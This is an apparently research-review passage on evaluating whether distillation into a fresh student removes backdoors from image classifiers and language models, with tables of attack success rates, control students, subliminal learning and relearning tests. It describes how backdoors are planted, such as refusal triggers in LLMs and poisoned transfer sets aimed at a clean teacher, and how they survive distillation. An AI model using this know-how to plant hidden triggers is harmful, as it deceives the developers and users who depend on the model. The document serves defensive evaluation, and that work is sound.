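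In a related test, Li and colleagues used Neural Attention Distillation to repair a backdoored student with teachers of five architectures, each trained from scratch on clean data. Attack success rates were between 2.95% and 4.68%. The test shows that various clean teachers can repair one poisoned student, but a defender with a fresh student needs to know whether that student stays clean when the teacher is poisoned.

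Han and colleagues left transformers out of their sweep because the attack failed on them. They report that accuracy fell below 30% when they tried BadEncoder on vision transformers.

Attack success can vary widely between types of network, which a sweep over three ResNets cannot show. Abad and colleagues tested Trap and Replace, a defence that works during training, on CIFAR-100. Attack success was about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, and about 51% on a vision transformer.

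### Newer attacks

Han and colleagues also tried three more recent attacks on encoders:

| Attack | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL | 44.05% | 9.68% |
| BLTO | 52.45% | 40.95% |
| DRUPE | 76.68% | 11.37% |

They describe these attacks as much stronger than the earlier ones, but all three start with far lower success rates than BadEncoder's 99%. CTRL and DRUPE end at about the attack success rate a clean model would have with ten equally common classes.

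BLTO is the exception, keeping more than three quarters of its original success rate. It optimises the trigger and the encoder's features together, and Han and colleagues think this mixes the backdoor with features that the encoder needs for ordinary images. If so, matching the teacher's features on clean images would transfer the backdoor too. This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that fresh students could also acquire the backdoor, since they learn from the same features.

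A less worrying possibility is that BLTO's trigger also fools clean models, as ADBA's did on CIFAR-10. Much of the 40.95% would then occur without a backdoor. Testing the trigger on a student distilled from a never-poisoned encoder would settle this.

### The target class

Han and colleagues used one target class per task, and Li and colleagues used label 0 for all six of their main attacks. Testing a single target class is normal, but it doesn't show whether the same defence would work as well if the attacker had chosen another class.

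The choice of target class affects how well the attack works. *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports results for nine target classes in CIFAR-100, using a version of the *BadNets* attack that leaves the labels of poisoned images unchanged. With 20% of the target class's images poisoned in each case, the attack succeeded 96.28% of the time for class 40 but only 46.57% for class 60. If a defence reduced both rates to 5%, it would have removed most of a strong backdoor in class 40, whereas the backdoor in class 60 already failed more than half the time before the defence was applied.

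There is little evidence about removal. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* (2025) comes closest, testing a removal method against the *BadNets* trigger across CIFAR-10 target classes. The standard deviation of its combined score was only 0.015. If that score weights attack success by one half, as BackdoorBench's rating does, 0.015 corresponds to about three points of attack success. The result is reassuring, but it concerns the simplest kind of trigger and a method that edits the suspect model. The standard deviation also doesn't show how badly the method did on the worst class.

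*IBD-PSC* (2024) covers all ten CIFAR-10 classes as targets and three attacks, also with little variation in the results, but it detects triggered inputs rather than removing the backdoor. Detection can work equally well for every target class even when removal does not. No published study appears to sweep over target classes for distillation into a fresh student.

An attacker can also use several targets at once. Jia, Liu and Gong planted three backdoors in one encoder. A white square led to "airplane", a green one to "truck" and a purple one to "horse". All three worked more than 99.7% of the time, and clean accuracy was about half a percentage point lower than with a clean encoder.

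In an all-to-all attack, one trigger makes the model assign inputs from every class to a different class, for example each label to the next. This kind of backdoor is harder to plant than one with a single target. Li and colleagues reported a success rate of 79% before their defence and 9.7% after it, averaged over the ten classes. With a single target, the same defence reduced the success rate of the same kind of trigger to 4.77%.

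The floor for such an attack is usually low, because no image starts out in its target class. A student with 81% accuracy and evenly spread errors would put an image in the attacker's target class about 2% of the time. The 9.7% is therefore probably above the floor, although a real model's errors are never spread that evenly.

Other results also suggest that single-target tests are too easy. *Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) reports that all-to-all versions of three attacks were harder to remove than single-target ones. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, found that attacks with several target classes withstand current defences. They also made these attacks more successful, by an average of 6.7% on CIFAR-10 and 16.4% on CIFAR-100, by choosing which classes to map to which. This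 weakens the usual objection to testing such attacks, which is that they seldom work well.

Some defences can fail against all-to-all attacks because they need to identify a target class. *Prototype Guided Backdoor Defense* has this limitation in its basic method, so it had to be given the all-to-all pattern or use a variant that needs no target. Distillation into a fresh student doesn't depend on guessing the target, so it might be expected to handle these attacks better, but this still needs to be tested.

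### How narrow published evaluations are

Han and colleagues' choice of settings is typical of the field. Abad and colleagues reviewed defence papers and found that over 73% tested on handwritten digits (MNIST) or CIFAR-10 and about 20% on ImageNet-1K, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Most papers used three datasets and one to three types of network, usually ResNets. The newest of the five most common attacks dates from 2021. About 58% of the defences faced an attacker who knew how the defence worked.

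The reviewers then ran more than 3,000 experiments with five attacks, four networks and three datasets. Neural Attention Distillation was one of the better defences on CIFAR-100, where it cut the attack success rate of simple local or overlaid triggers to 1% or less. Its average attack success rate there was still around 25%, so some of the other triggers must have succeeded far more often. On ImageNet-1K it badly damaged clean accuracy. The reviewers ran every defence with its default settings, which they admit probably underestimates several of them. These results show how much a defence's performance can change outside the settings in which people usually test it, although none of the experiments measured distillation into a fresh student.

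Their averages need the same scrutiny as Han and colleagues' headline. On CIFAR-100, Neural Attention Distillation left an average attack success rate of about 33% when the attacker had poisoned 1% of the training data, but only about 21% at a poisoning rate of 5%. The entire difference could come from which attacks each average includes, rather than from heavier poisoning being easier to remove. Narcissus, one of the hardest attacks, poisons only images of the target class, and a whole class is just 1% of CIFAR-100, so the average at 5% presumably leaves it out.

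The reviewers also ran each defence ten times with one network, one trigger and one poisoning rate. Clean accuracy hardly changed between runs for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. Anyone who runs each setting in a sweep only once can easily mistake this variation for an effect of the architecture or trigger size.

### A minimal grid

Abad and colleagues recommend choosing settings that differ in kind over simply adding more of them. For a fresh student, a small grid could look like this:

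| What varies | Default | Other settings |
|---|---|---|
| Target | An ordinary class | The class a clean student predicts most often for triggered images; the one it predicts least often; all-to-all |
| Trigger size | The attack's usual size | The smallest that works reliably on the suspect; the largest that leaves objects recognisable |
| Networks | The same small convolutional network for suspect and student | A larger suspect; a student from another convolutional family; a transformer for both |
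| Attack | A patch | A faint change to the whole image; a trigger optimised together with the model's features |

Testing every combination would take 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 = 144 settings. Changing one thing at a time takes only 11, but it misses effects that depend on two changes together. For instance, Han and colleagues' largest trigger left a high attack success rate on STL10 but a rate near zero on traffic signs. A twelfth setting should therefore combine the hardest choice from each row, as long as the attack still works in that setting.

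Twelve settings with three training runs each require 36 students. The floors require fewer, because a never-poisoned student has no target class or trigger of its own. The evaluator can test every trigger on the same student and count its predictions for any target class. Three such students for each of the four pairs of networks add 12, for a total of 48. Claims about more than one dataset require repeating the grid on each dataset.

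Each cell of the table should include the suspect's attack success rate, the student's rate, the floor and both models' clean accuracy. The table should include settings where the attack never worked on the suspect, marked as failed attacks, but the average should exclude them. Students that lost too much accuracy should also be marked, since they can also have low attack success rates. In Han and colleagues' comparison of distillation losses, the student with the lowest attack success rate, 0.20%, had 12.88% accuracy.

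The evaluator should then report the worst cell alongside the mean. An attacker who knows the defence can choose the setting where it fails, so the mean describes the risk only if attackers choose at random. The worst cell is the one whose attack success rate is furthest above its floor, and it may not have the highest rate. When Han and colleagues' random students face BadEncoder, the rate is by far the highest on house numbers, at 35%, but this is below the floor for house numbers. The rate on traffic signs is only 5.6%, but it is the furthest above its floor.

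The worst of twelve cells will look bad partly by chance. If the defence removes every backdoor but each cell still has a 5% chance of appearing to contain one, the chance that at least one cell appears to is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46%. The evaluator should therefore rerun the worst cell with new seeds for both the suspect and the student, and report the original and new results.

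## Training control students to find where a remaining backdoor comes from

A distilled student that still responds to the trigger may have learned to do so from the teacher's ordinary answers or from triggered inputs in the transfer set. It may also respond to any unusual input, so that the attacker's trigger has no special effect. The attack success rate can be the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Cleaner data won't help if the student learns the backdoor from the teacher's ordinary answers, and a different teacher may not help if the student learns it from the labels in the transfer set.

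An evaluator can separate these cases by training more students, each of which differs from the original in one respect:

| Control | What changes | What a response well above the floor would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Undistilled student | No distillation at all | The starting weights already contain the behaviour |
| Student of the never-poisoned twin | The teacher | The transfer set is enough |
| Clean-transfer student | No triggered inputs in the transfer set | The teacher's ordinary answers are enough |
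| No-teacher student | Same inputs, but the answers come from elsewhere | The labelled examples are enough |
| Text-only student (language models) | Trains on the teacher's text without its probabilities | The text is enough |

If the original student responds to the trigger but neither the twin's student nor the clean-transfer student does, the backdoor needs both a backdoored teacher and triggered inputs. The student learns the backdoor from the teacher's outputs on those inputs, so removing either one should prevent it.

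### Selectivity

Sumit and colleagues trained three of these controls, the clean-transfer, no-teacher and text-only students. They used three families of language models, each with a larger teacher and a smaller student: Qwen2.5 (3 billion and 0.5 billion parameters), Llama 3.2 (3 billion and 1 billion) and Gemma 3 (4 billion and 1 billion). The trigger was always the string "tq". Half of the teachers learned to refuse when it appeared at a random place in the prompt, and the other half when it appeared at the end. There were three teachers for each family and trigger position, 18 in total.

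Each teacher answered 3,000 prompts, of which 150 (5%) contained the trigger, and the student learned from both the teacher's text and its probabilities. The researchers then gave every model the same 120 new instructions with the trigger, with each of six control strings (zx, qv, vk, jx, wz and zq), and with nothing added. They summarised the results as selectivity:

selectivity = refusal rate with the trigger − average refusal rate with the six control strings

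The Qwen models with randomly placed triggers show why this is useful. Their teachers refused 96.3% of prompts with the trigger and 51.4% with a control string, a selectivity of 0.963 − 0.514 = 0.449. The students refused 16.1% and 18.6% respectively, a selectivity of −0.025. They refused slightly more often with the control string than with the trigger, and they also refused 12.0% of prompts with nothing added, so they refuse too readily in general and "tq" has no special effect on them. Attack success alone would have suggested that they kept a weak backdoor that works 16% of the time.

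A backdoored model can have a selectivity near zero. The Qwen teachers with the trigger at the end refused on 99.5% of triggered prompts, 99.0% of prompts with a control string and 0.3% of unmodified prompts. Their selectivity is only 0.005 because almost any two letters at the end of a prompt set off their backdoor. An evaluator should therefore report all three rates alongside the selectivity.

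Measured selectivity also depends on the choice of controls. In a further test on Qwen, the trigger was a whole sentence asking the model to keep the current regulatory climate in mind. The teachers' selectivity was 0.17 against control sentences about other outside circumstances, such as the weather, but 0.93 against sentences about the reply, such as a request to be concise. An evaluator who used only the second kind of control would greatly overestimate how specific the backdoor is. For "tq", Sumit and colleagues didn't test near misses such as "TQ", so the students may be less selective than their scores suggest.

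### Students without a teacher

The no-teacher students trained on the same 3,000 prompts, with the trigger in the same 150. People had written the answers to the other 2,850, and the answer to each triggered prompt was the fixed refusal. The figures are averages over three teachers or students:

| Family | Trigger position | Distilled student, trigger | Distilled student, controls | Teacher's selectivity | Distilled student's selectivity | No-teacher student's selectivity |
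|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Random | 16% | 19% | 0.45 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen | End | 95% | 44% | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Llama | Random | 47% | 28% | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| Llama | End | 97% | 6% | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Gemma | Random | 79% | 26% | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.10 |
| Gemma | End | 97% | 17% | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

When the trigger came at the end, 150 examples were enough for Llama and Gemma students to learn the backdoor without a teacher. These students refused on 87% to 93% of triggered prompts and were nearly as selective as the distilled ones. The teacher's selectivity also made little difference. Llama's three teachers for this trigger position had selectivities of 0.61, 0.09 and 0.19, but their students all reached about 0.91.

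The teacher still contributes to the backdoor, because in the distillation runs the attacker controls some of the prompts but the teacher writes the answers. A clean teacher would presumably have answered the triggered prompts normally, leaving the student no refusals to copy. The no-teacher students show that once triggered prompts are paired with refusals, it hardly matters who wrote the refusals.

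The teacher mattered more when the trigger appeared at random places. Distillation raised selectivity by 0.16 in Llama and 0.44 in Gemma compared with no-teacher students. Sumit and colleagues suggest, but don't test, that a trigger at the end always has the same surroundings, so 150 examples show the student a consistent pattern, whereas a trigger inside the prompt appears in 150 different contexts.

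Qwen's small student needed the teacher even when the trigger was at the end. Without a teacher it refused on about 10% of triggered prompts, compared with 95% after distillation. Text-only students refused on 62% and had a selectivity of 0.398, so the teacher's text accounts for about three quarters of the difference:

(0.398 − 0.013) / (0.513 − 0.013) = 0.77

The text-only and no-teacher students were trained on the same refusals to the same triggered prompts. Only the answers to the 2,850 clean prompts differed, so the teacher's clean answers must have helped the text-only student learn the backdoor. The researchers think that a small model fits text from its own model family more easily than human writing, which leaves more capacity for the few poisoned examples. Consistent with this, the average training loss was 0.6 to 1.0 on the teacher's text and 1.9 to 2.1 on the human answers.

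If they are right, text from a clean teacher would help just as much, and most of the Qwen teacher's apparent contribution has nothing to do with its backdoor. An evaluator could check this by having the never-poisoned twin answer the clean prompts and attaching the fixed refusal to the triggered ones. Sumit and colleagues propose a similar test, rewriting the human answers in the teacher's style, but didn't run it.

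Qwen students refused far more often when trained on more triggered prompts. With 60 triggered prompts, all with the string at the end, students refused on 7.0% of triggered test prompts and 6.3% of those with control strings. With 150, the rates were 95.0% and 43.7%. A student that passes with a lightly contaminated transfer set may therefore fail with a slightly more contaminated one.

Together, these experiments took about 300 GPU-hours, mostly on one consumer graphics card, so for models of this size, the compute needed to train control students is a weak reason to leave them out.

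### Testing the trigger in the wrong place

A test can miss a backdoor if it puts the trigger in the wrong position. Gemma teachers that had learned the trigger at the end of the prompt also refused on 44%, 84% and 89% of prompts with the trigger inside the prompt. Their students refused on only 10% to 14% of these. An evaluator who tested only this position would conclude that distillation had removed most of the backdoor, but the same students refused on 85% to 88% of prompts with the trigger at the end.

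The no-teacher Gemma students had almost the same pattern, at 11% to 12% with the trigger inside the prompt and 77% to 79% with it at the end. The students' training data therefore seems to determine where the trigger works, even when the teacher's backdoor works anywhere. An evaluator should test several positions, including those that the teacher's training data didn't use. Llama students that had learned the trigger at random places refused 46% of prompts when it was inside and 76% when it was at the end.

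Small changes in format also affect the rates. When Sumit and colleagues attached the string slightly differently for the position tests, the rates for the students trained with the trigger at the end fell by about ten points in all three families.

A broken teacher can produce an even more misleading result. In an early Gemma run, which the researchers discarded, the software didn't recognise the names of some saved weights and silently replaced them with random ones. A student distilled from such a teacher would have a low attack success rate for a reason unrelated to the defence. After that run, the researchers distilled from a Gemma teacher only if it refused at least 80% of triggered prompts and at most 20% of clean ones. Any evaluation of distillation should include this check.

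### When no transfer prompt contains the trigger

When the transfer set contained no triggered prompts, selectivity was within 0.004 of zero for every family and position. This is good evidence that a backdoor triggered by a plain rare string doesn't pass to the student through ordinary answers, but the result depends on counting only responses that begin with the exact refusal.

Mansurov and colleagues found that exact matching can miss a backdoor entirely. It gave an attack success rate of 0.0% for every one of their distilled students, while a language model that judged whether each response was a refusal gave rates of up to 85.5% for the same students. The judge agreed with human labels on 98% of 50 sampled responses. The students had learned to refuse, but their wording differed from the target sentence. Sumit and colleagues used a short, ordinary apology as their target. A student might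 reproduce that more readily than Mansurov and colleagues' longer sentence, so exact matching may have missed fewer refusals in Sumit and colleagues' experiments. Rescoring the clean-transfer students with a judge would show whether it missed any.

Common trigger words can't be the whole reason why Mansurov and colleagues' students acquired a backdoor and Sumit and colleagues' clean-transfer students didn't. Mansurov and colleagues' most successful trigger combined common words to help it survive distillation, but they also tested the rare word "BadMagic". Students that matched the teacher's probabilities on ordinary instructions refused 11% to 41.5% of prompts with this word, compared with 0% to 4% before distillation. Differences in scoring and training may also have contributed, since Mansurov and colleagues' students learned only from probabilities and for three passes through the data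 instead of two.

Mansurov and colleagues didn't test control strings. Some of their students' responses were about the trigger itself, for example that "BadMagic" isn't valid in a database query. Others were that the question was unclear. These students might refuse any prompt containing a word that doesn't belong, and a comparison with clean prompts can't rule that out. Measuring judged refusals on prompts with control strings would show how much of the 85.5% is specific to the trigger.

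Sumit and colleagues' study has other limits. It covers one rare string and one refusal in models of at most 4 billion parameters, with three teachers per setting. The model families differ in student size, compression and pretraining, so the results don't explain why Qwen behaved differently. The students also started from pretrained, instruction-tuned models that could already refuse and only had to learn when to do so. A classifier that starts from random weights has much more to learn, so the threshold of 60 to 150 examples doesn't apply to it.

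### A clean teacher with a poisoned transfer set

A randomly initialised image classifier can also acquire a backdoor from its transfer set, even if the teacher is clean. *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, by Ma, Wu and colleagues, compared two kinds of poisoned images, both with a small white square as the trigger and the attacker's target as the label.

The ordinary poisoned images were normal photographs with the square added and a wrong label. A clean teacher ignores the square and predicts the true class, so its prediction differs from the label. On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded almost every time when the student learned only from labels (α = 0), and almost never when it learned only from the teacher (α = 1). Dropping the label term therefore protects well against this kind of poison if the teacher is clean.

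For the other kind, Ma and colleagues altered the images until the clean teacher classified them as the target class. The teacher's prediction then matches the label, so dropping the label term doesn't help. With the most effective alterations, attack success was 99% to 100% at both α = 0.5 and α = 1, compared with 3% to 4% for students trained on clean data. The poisoned students were no less accurate than the clean ones. The researchers measured success on ordinary photographs with only the square added, so the students had learned to respond to the square itself.

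The poison doesn't need to be a large part of the transfer set. The attack covered one pair of classes, deer and frogs, and replacing 10% of the deer images (500 of the 50,000 training images, or 1%) gave a success rate of about 75%.

The clean teacher would pass any test with the trigger, because it correctly classifies ordinary photographs with the square added. Testing the teacher therefore can't show that the student is safe. Distilling a student from the never-poisoned twin on the same transfer set would reveal the problem, because that student would respond to the trigger too.

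An attacker needs access to the teacher to choose these images. This is a strong assumption if the defender trained the teacher, but not if the attacker supplied it.

The floor depended on the student's architecture here too. In an experiment with ten ImageNet classes and α = 0.5, the square alone made a convolutional student classify 7% of chihuahua photographs as the target class, "Egyptian cat". The rate was 39% for a small vision transformer with the same teacher. Neither student was trained on poisoned data.

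### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A clean transfer set might still carry something from the teacher. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student picks up a trait from data that has nothing to do with it. Their standard experiment works like this:

1. Instruct a language model to love owls, and use it as the teacher.
2. Have it continue lists of random numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything except numbers.
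3. Train a student on the remaining lists, without the instruction about owls.
4. Ask the student for its favourite animal.

The student names owls more often than before. In the original experiments, this happened only when the teacher and student were built from the same pretrained base model.

A short calculation shows why shared starting weights help. Suppose that the shared weights are θ₀ and the teacher's are θ₀ + εd, where εd is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. On some input, the teacher's outputs differ from the starting model's by about εJd, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student starts at θ₀ and takes one small step to reduce its squared error on this input, its weights change by:

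η · ε · JᵀJd

Here η is the step size. The dot product of this change with d is η · ε · ‖Jd‖², which is never negative, so the step can't move the student against the teacher's change, whatever the input is about. This guarantee no longer holds if the student starts from other weights, because its J is different and its outputs differ from the teacher's for many reasons besides the trait. Even with shared weights, the calculation doesn't show how much of the trait will pass to the student.

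Students may also pick up something cruder than the teacher's trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students on numbers from teachers instructed to hate cats. When asked which animal they loved, these students named a cat 39% of the time, compared with 42% for students of cat-loving teachers and 8% for the original model. They had mostly picked up the topic but not the attitude, so a teacher with the opposite behaviour is another useful control.

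A backdoor is harder to pass on than a preference, because the student has to learn a condition as well as a behaviour. Mansurov and colleagues compared how a refusal backdoor and knowledge of two multiple-choice science tests, GPQA and ARC-Challenge, pass from teacher to student. They trained some teachers on test material and others to refuse when a trigger appeared, then trained students on 3,000 number sequences from each teacher.

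The students of the test-trained teachers gained an average of 3.2 points on GPQA and 2.4 on ARC-Challenge. For one small Qwen student, the researchers also ran a control with a teacher that hadn't trained on the tests. On ARC-Challenge, the student gained 6.3 points with the test-trained teacher and lost 2.6 with the control, a convincing difference. On GPQA, it gained 3.5 points with the test-trained teacher and 2.0 with the control. That gap is only three of the 198 questions, so it could easily be chance. Each result comes from a single run.

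The refusal backdoor didn't pass to the students through the number sequences. They refused 0% to 5.5% of triggered prompts, about the same as before distillation. Mansurov and colleagues explain that test knowledge changes the teacher's outputs in many places, while a backdoor barely changes them unless the trigger is present.

But 3,000 sequences may be too few. Dubiński and colleagues passed a backdoor through the text of number sequences using 4.5 million of them, and their student first answered in French only after about 3.4 million training examples. When their students matched the teacher's probabilities instead, 90,000 sequences were enough. Matching probabilities on the number sequences also changed Mansurov and colleagues' results. One student trained this way refused on 35% of prompts containing the trigger "86465", compared with 5.5% before distillation. In both studies, the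 students with the clearest transfer through numbers started from the teacher's base model.

### What "fresh" must mean for a pretrained student

A defender who wants a useful language model will almost always start from a pretrained one. Even if its weights don't come from the suspect model, the two may be closely related, and the suspect's own base model is the worst starting point.

The evidence on unrelated models is mixed. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that none of the three animal preferences tested transferred in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, two model families from different developers. For example, a Qwen student named tigers 8.4% of the time before training with an OLMo teacher that preferred tigers, and 2.6% afterward.

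Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between unrelated models, though usually much less. They used small language models and gave each student a matched control, which trained on numbers from a teacher with no added preference. The table shows how often a student preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control did, and how large the increase over its own control was in those runs:

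| What teacher and student share | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither, but the same architecture | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

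The 19% is 5,010 runs, which is too many to explain by chance. If the teacher's preference had no effect, there would be at most 586 such runs 95% of the time. The typical increase was tiny, but the largest was 61 points, so using an unrelated base model reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models, the family in the first four rows, often came after long training that had also damaged the student's language ability.

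Using an unrelated base model gave less protection when students were trained to match the teacher's probabilities. Preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, including some pairs from different model families. Much of the signal came from the probabilities the teacher gave to animal names, even where the text contained none. When Tang and colleagues removed those names from the loss, transfer from a small model to a larger one almost vanished. A defender who doesn't know the target behaviour wouldn't know which words to remove. These experiments cover only simple preferences, and nobody has yet measured how often a backdoor passes between unrelated base models.

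Training all of the student's weights isn't a reliable safeguard either. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that transfer disappeared when they did this and appeared only with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals fixed. But Tang and colleagues did get transfer when they trained all the weights of a smaller model.

The wording around the test prompt also affects the result. Nief and colleagues trained a student with Qwen's standard opening instruction. When they tested it with the same instruction, 50.4% of its answers named wolves. When they removed the instruction from the test, the rate fell to 12.9%, close to the original model's 8.9%. As with the position of "tq", a student can look clean because the test differs from its training.

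To call a pretrained student fresh, an evaluator should therefore establish more than that its weights have a different name:

1. The student and the suspect come from different base models, preferably from different developers. Names aren't enough to confirm this. Tang and colleagues discovered that a set of published models, released as having different initial weights, hadn't used different random seeds for them. If two models have the same architecture, the evaluator can compare their weights directly.
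2. The student doesn't respond to the trigger before distillation. Two unrelated models may have read the same poisoned web pages, and Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor during pretraining.
3. A second copy of the student, distilled from the never-poisoned twin on the same transfer set, responds no less often to the trigger. If the suspect's student responds more often, it has inherited something from the suspect, however unrelated the two models are.
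4. The tests include the opening instruction and prompt format that the student saw during distillation, as well as those it will see in use.

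## Testing whether a silent backdoor can be brought back

A student can fail to respond to the original trigger in any position or format and still be unusually easy to turn back into a backdoored model. An auditor can check for this with a reactivation test, which tries variations of the trigger to find one that works, or with a relearning test, which briefly retrains the student on a few triggered examples to see how fast the backdoor returns. An attacker who can't modify the student can still attempt reactivation by choosing what to send it. People also often fine-tune the models they use, and the student could relearn the backdoor if the new data contains some of the attacker's examples.

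Either test can make any model misbehave if the auditor applies it strongly enough, so a result means little until the auditor has applied the same test just as strongly to a model that was never poisoned.

### Changing the trigger

Zhu and colleagues looked for a single small change to the trigger that would work on every image. No pixel could change by more than 5% of the brightness range. If p is the model's probability for the target class and q is its probability for the strongest other class, the search tries to make this loss small over 1,000 triggered images:

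−ln p − ln(1 − q)

An attacker who has the model's weights can follow the gradient of this loss. An attacker who can only query the model can try random square-shaped changes to the image and keep those that lower the loss, using up to 10,000 queries per image. The table shows both versions on CIFAR-10, averaged over seven attacks. FT-SAM fine-tunes the suspect model to make it less sensitive to small weight changes, and FST replaces its final layer with a new, random one before fine-tuning.

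| Model | Original trigger | Altered trigger, with weights | Altered trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |
| Never-poisoned model | Not reported | 85.0% | 57.0% |

The search that uses the weights fools never-poisoned models 85.0% of the time (last row). On average, it fooled I-BAU's models no more often than these clean models, and SAU's only 6.5 points more often. Without the last row, all six defences would seem to have failed. With queries only, three of the six defences have lower rates than the clean models, so the query results for those three are no evidence that a backdoor survived.

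The averages also combine very different results. With full access to the weights, I-BAU's rate was 21.8% for the Input-Aware attack and between 90% and 99.6% for the other six. Some of those six may well be above the floor, but Zhu and colleagues give only one average for clean models. Neural Cleanse left four of the seven backdoors almost untouched, so much of its 97.6% average comes from backdoors it never removed.

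The test is more informative when it succeeds less often on clean models. On Tiny ImageNet, the search with full access succeeded on 71.0% of triggered images for defended models and 39.8% for clean ones. With queries only, the rates were 40.8% and 14.0%. These gaps of 31 and 27 points are much better evidence of surviving backdoors than the CIFAR-10 results. Success also depends on how much the search may change the image, and at a generous limit the rate will be near 100% for both defended and clean models. An auditor should therefore run the search at several limits and compare the two models at each one.

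The query search can also weaken a trigger. After Neural Attention Distillation, one trigger that blends a picture into the whole image still worked 47.6% of the time in its original form, but only 14.1% of the time after the search altered it. A real attacker would keep the original, so an auditor should include the unaltered trigger among the candidates.

In a third version, the attacker has neither the weights nor many queries, so they run several defences on private copies of the suspect and find a change that works on the defended copies. Zhu and colleagues report that such changes worked on 80.6% of triggered images for SAU and 70.3% for FST, but they give no figure for clean models. Their results for FT-SAM are probably a copying error, since all seven match I-BAU's full-access search results to the second decimal. This version is still the most realistic for a fresh student, since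 the attacker can practise on similar students.

### Separating a backdoor from an ordinary weakness

Min and colleagues ran into the same problem with a different search. They first retrained a defended model until its backdoor came back. They then trained a small network to change each image faintly so that the defended model would give the same output as the retrained one. The changes worked on the defended model, but they also fooled clean models.

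They fixed this by adding a penalty whenever the changed image fooled a model whose backdoor they had removed using the true trigger. With the penalty, the attack success rate on five kinds of defended model rose by 66 points on average, while the changes mostly failed on clean models. The changes also had little effect on images without the trigger, which is a useful control because a change that works only with the trigger is probably using something the trigger left behind.

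The result for clean models is less convincing than it looks, because Min and colleagues trained the changes not to fool a model much like a clean one. It may also be possible to find a change that fools one clean model but not another. An auditor could check by running the same search on two never-poisoned models. If it succeeds as often, the 66 points are weak evidence about backdoors.

Defence papers have begun to include reactivation tests, but not always with a clean model for comparison. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) compares its method with FT-SAM and SAU on German traffic signs, and reports that altered triggers succeeded less than 50% of the time in half of the scenarios. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on the same dataset, a query-only search fooled clean models 50.9% of the time. The two searches differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable,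 but a success rate just under 50% could occur even if no backdoor remained.

### Comparing the models' insides

Zhu and colleagues also looked for backdoors in the models' activations. Their backdoor existence coefficient compares a defended model with the suspect it came from and with a clean model, using a set of triggered images:

1. In each layer of the suspect, find the units whose activations change most when the trigger is present. Select the units in the same positions in the defended model and the clean model.
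2. Run the triggered images through all three models and record the activations of the selected units. Measure how similar each model's activations are to the suspect's with centred kernel alignment, a score from 0 to 1 that is high when two sets of units treat the same images as alike.
3. Rescale the similarity so that the clean model gets 0 and the suspect gets 1, and average over the layers.

If S is a model's similarity to the suspect in one layer, the coefficient is the average over layers of:

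(S of the defended model − S of the clean model) / (1 − S of the clean model)

The 1 is the suspect's similarity to itself. Suppose a network has two layers, the defended model's similarities are 0.8 and 0.9, and the clean model's are 0.3 and 0.5. The layers score (0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) ≈ 0.71 and (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.80, so the coefficient, their average, is about 0.76. The trigger may no longer change the defended model's final answer, but the model's units still respond to triggered images much as the suspect's did.

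In the experiments, the coefficients stayed well above zero even when the attack success rate was near zero. They were lowest for SAU, FT-SAM and I-BAU and notably high for FST. This makes sense, because FST randomises only the final layer, which cuts the connection to the target class, but the layers that detect the trigger can survive. For most attacks, defended models with higher coefficients were also easier to fool with an altered trigger, although each of these correlations rests on only six defences.

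The zero point is a problem because the order of units within a layer is arbitrary. Unit 17 in one network does not correspond to unit 17 in another network trained separately, so Step 1 compares the suspect's backdoor units with more or less random units in the clean model. A defended model that kept the suspect's weights also keeps its unit order and could get a high score for that reason alone, so the coefficient may partly measure whether a model descends from the suspect.

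An auditor could test this by computing the coefficient for a model repaired with the true trigger. Such a model keeps the suspect's weights but resists relearning the backdoor, so a high score would suggest that the coefficient mostly measures descent from the suspect. Zhu and colleagues don't report this comparison.

In its current form, the coefficient is almost useless for a fresh student, which could learn the whole backdoor and still score near zero because it would use different units from its teacher. Centred kernel alignment doesn't need matched units, so an auditor could select the most trigger-sensitive units in each model separately and use a student of the never-poisoned twin as the zero point. Nobody seems to have tried this on a student known to have a backdoor. Until someone does, a low score on this version is also weak evidence that a student has no backdoor.

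### Teaching the backdoor again

Relearning tests need no matched units. In Min and colleagues' version, the number of triggered images among the 1,000 depends on the attack. The table gives attack success rates before and after five epochs of relearning for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with the number of triggered images in the column headings:

| Model | Patch (5) | Blended noise (1) | Faint pattern that varies by image (10) | Clean-label attack (2) |
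|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never-poisoned | 0.6% → 0.2% | 0.9% → 8.1% | 0.6% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 1.3% |
| Exact purification | 0.9% → 1.1% | 3.4% → 4.9% | 0.5% → 2.5% | 0.5% → 0.4% |
| ANP | 4.2% → 100% | 0.3% → 54.9% | 0.4% → 82.7% | 0.9% → 97.9% |
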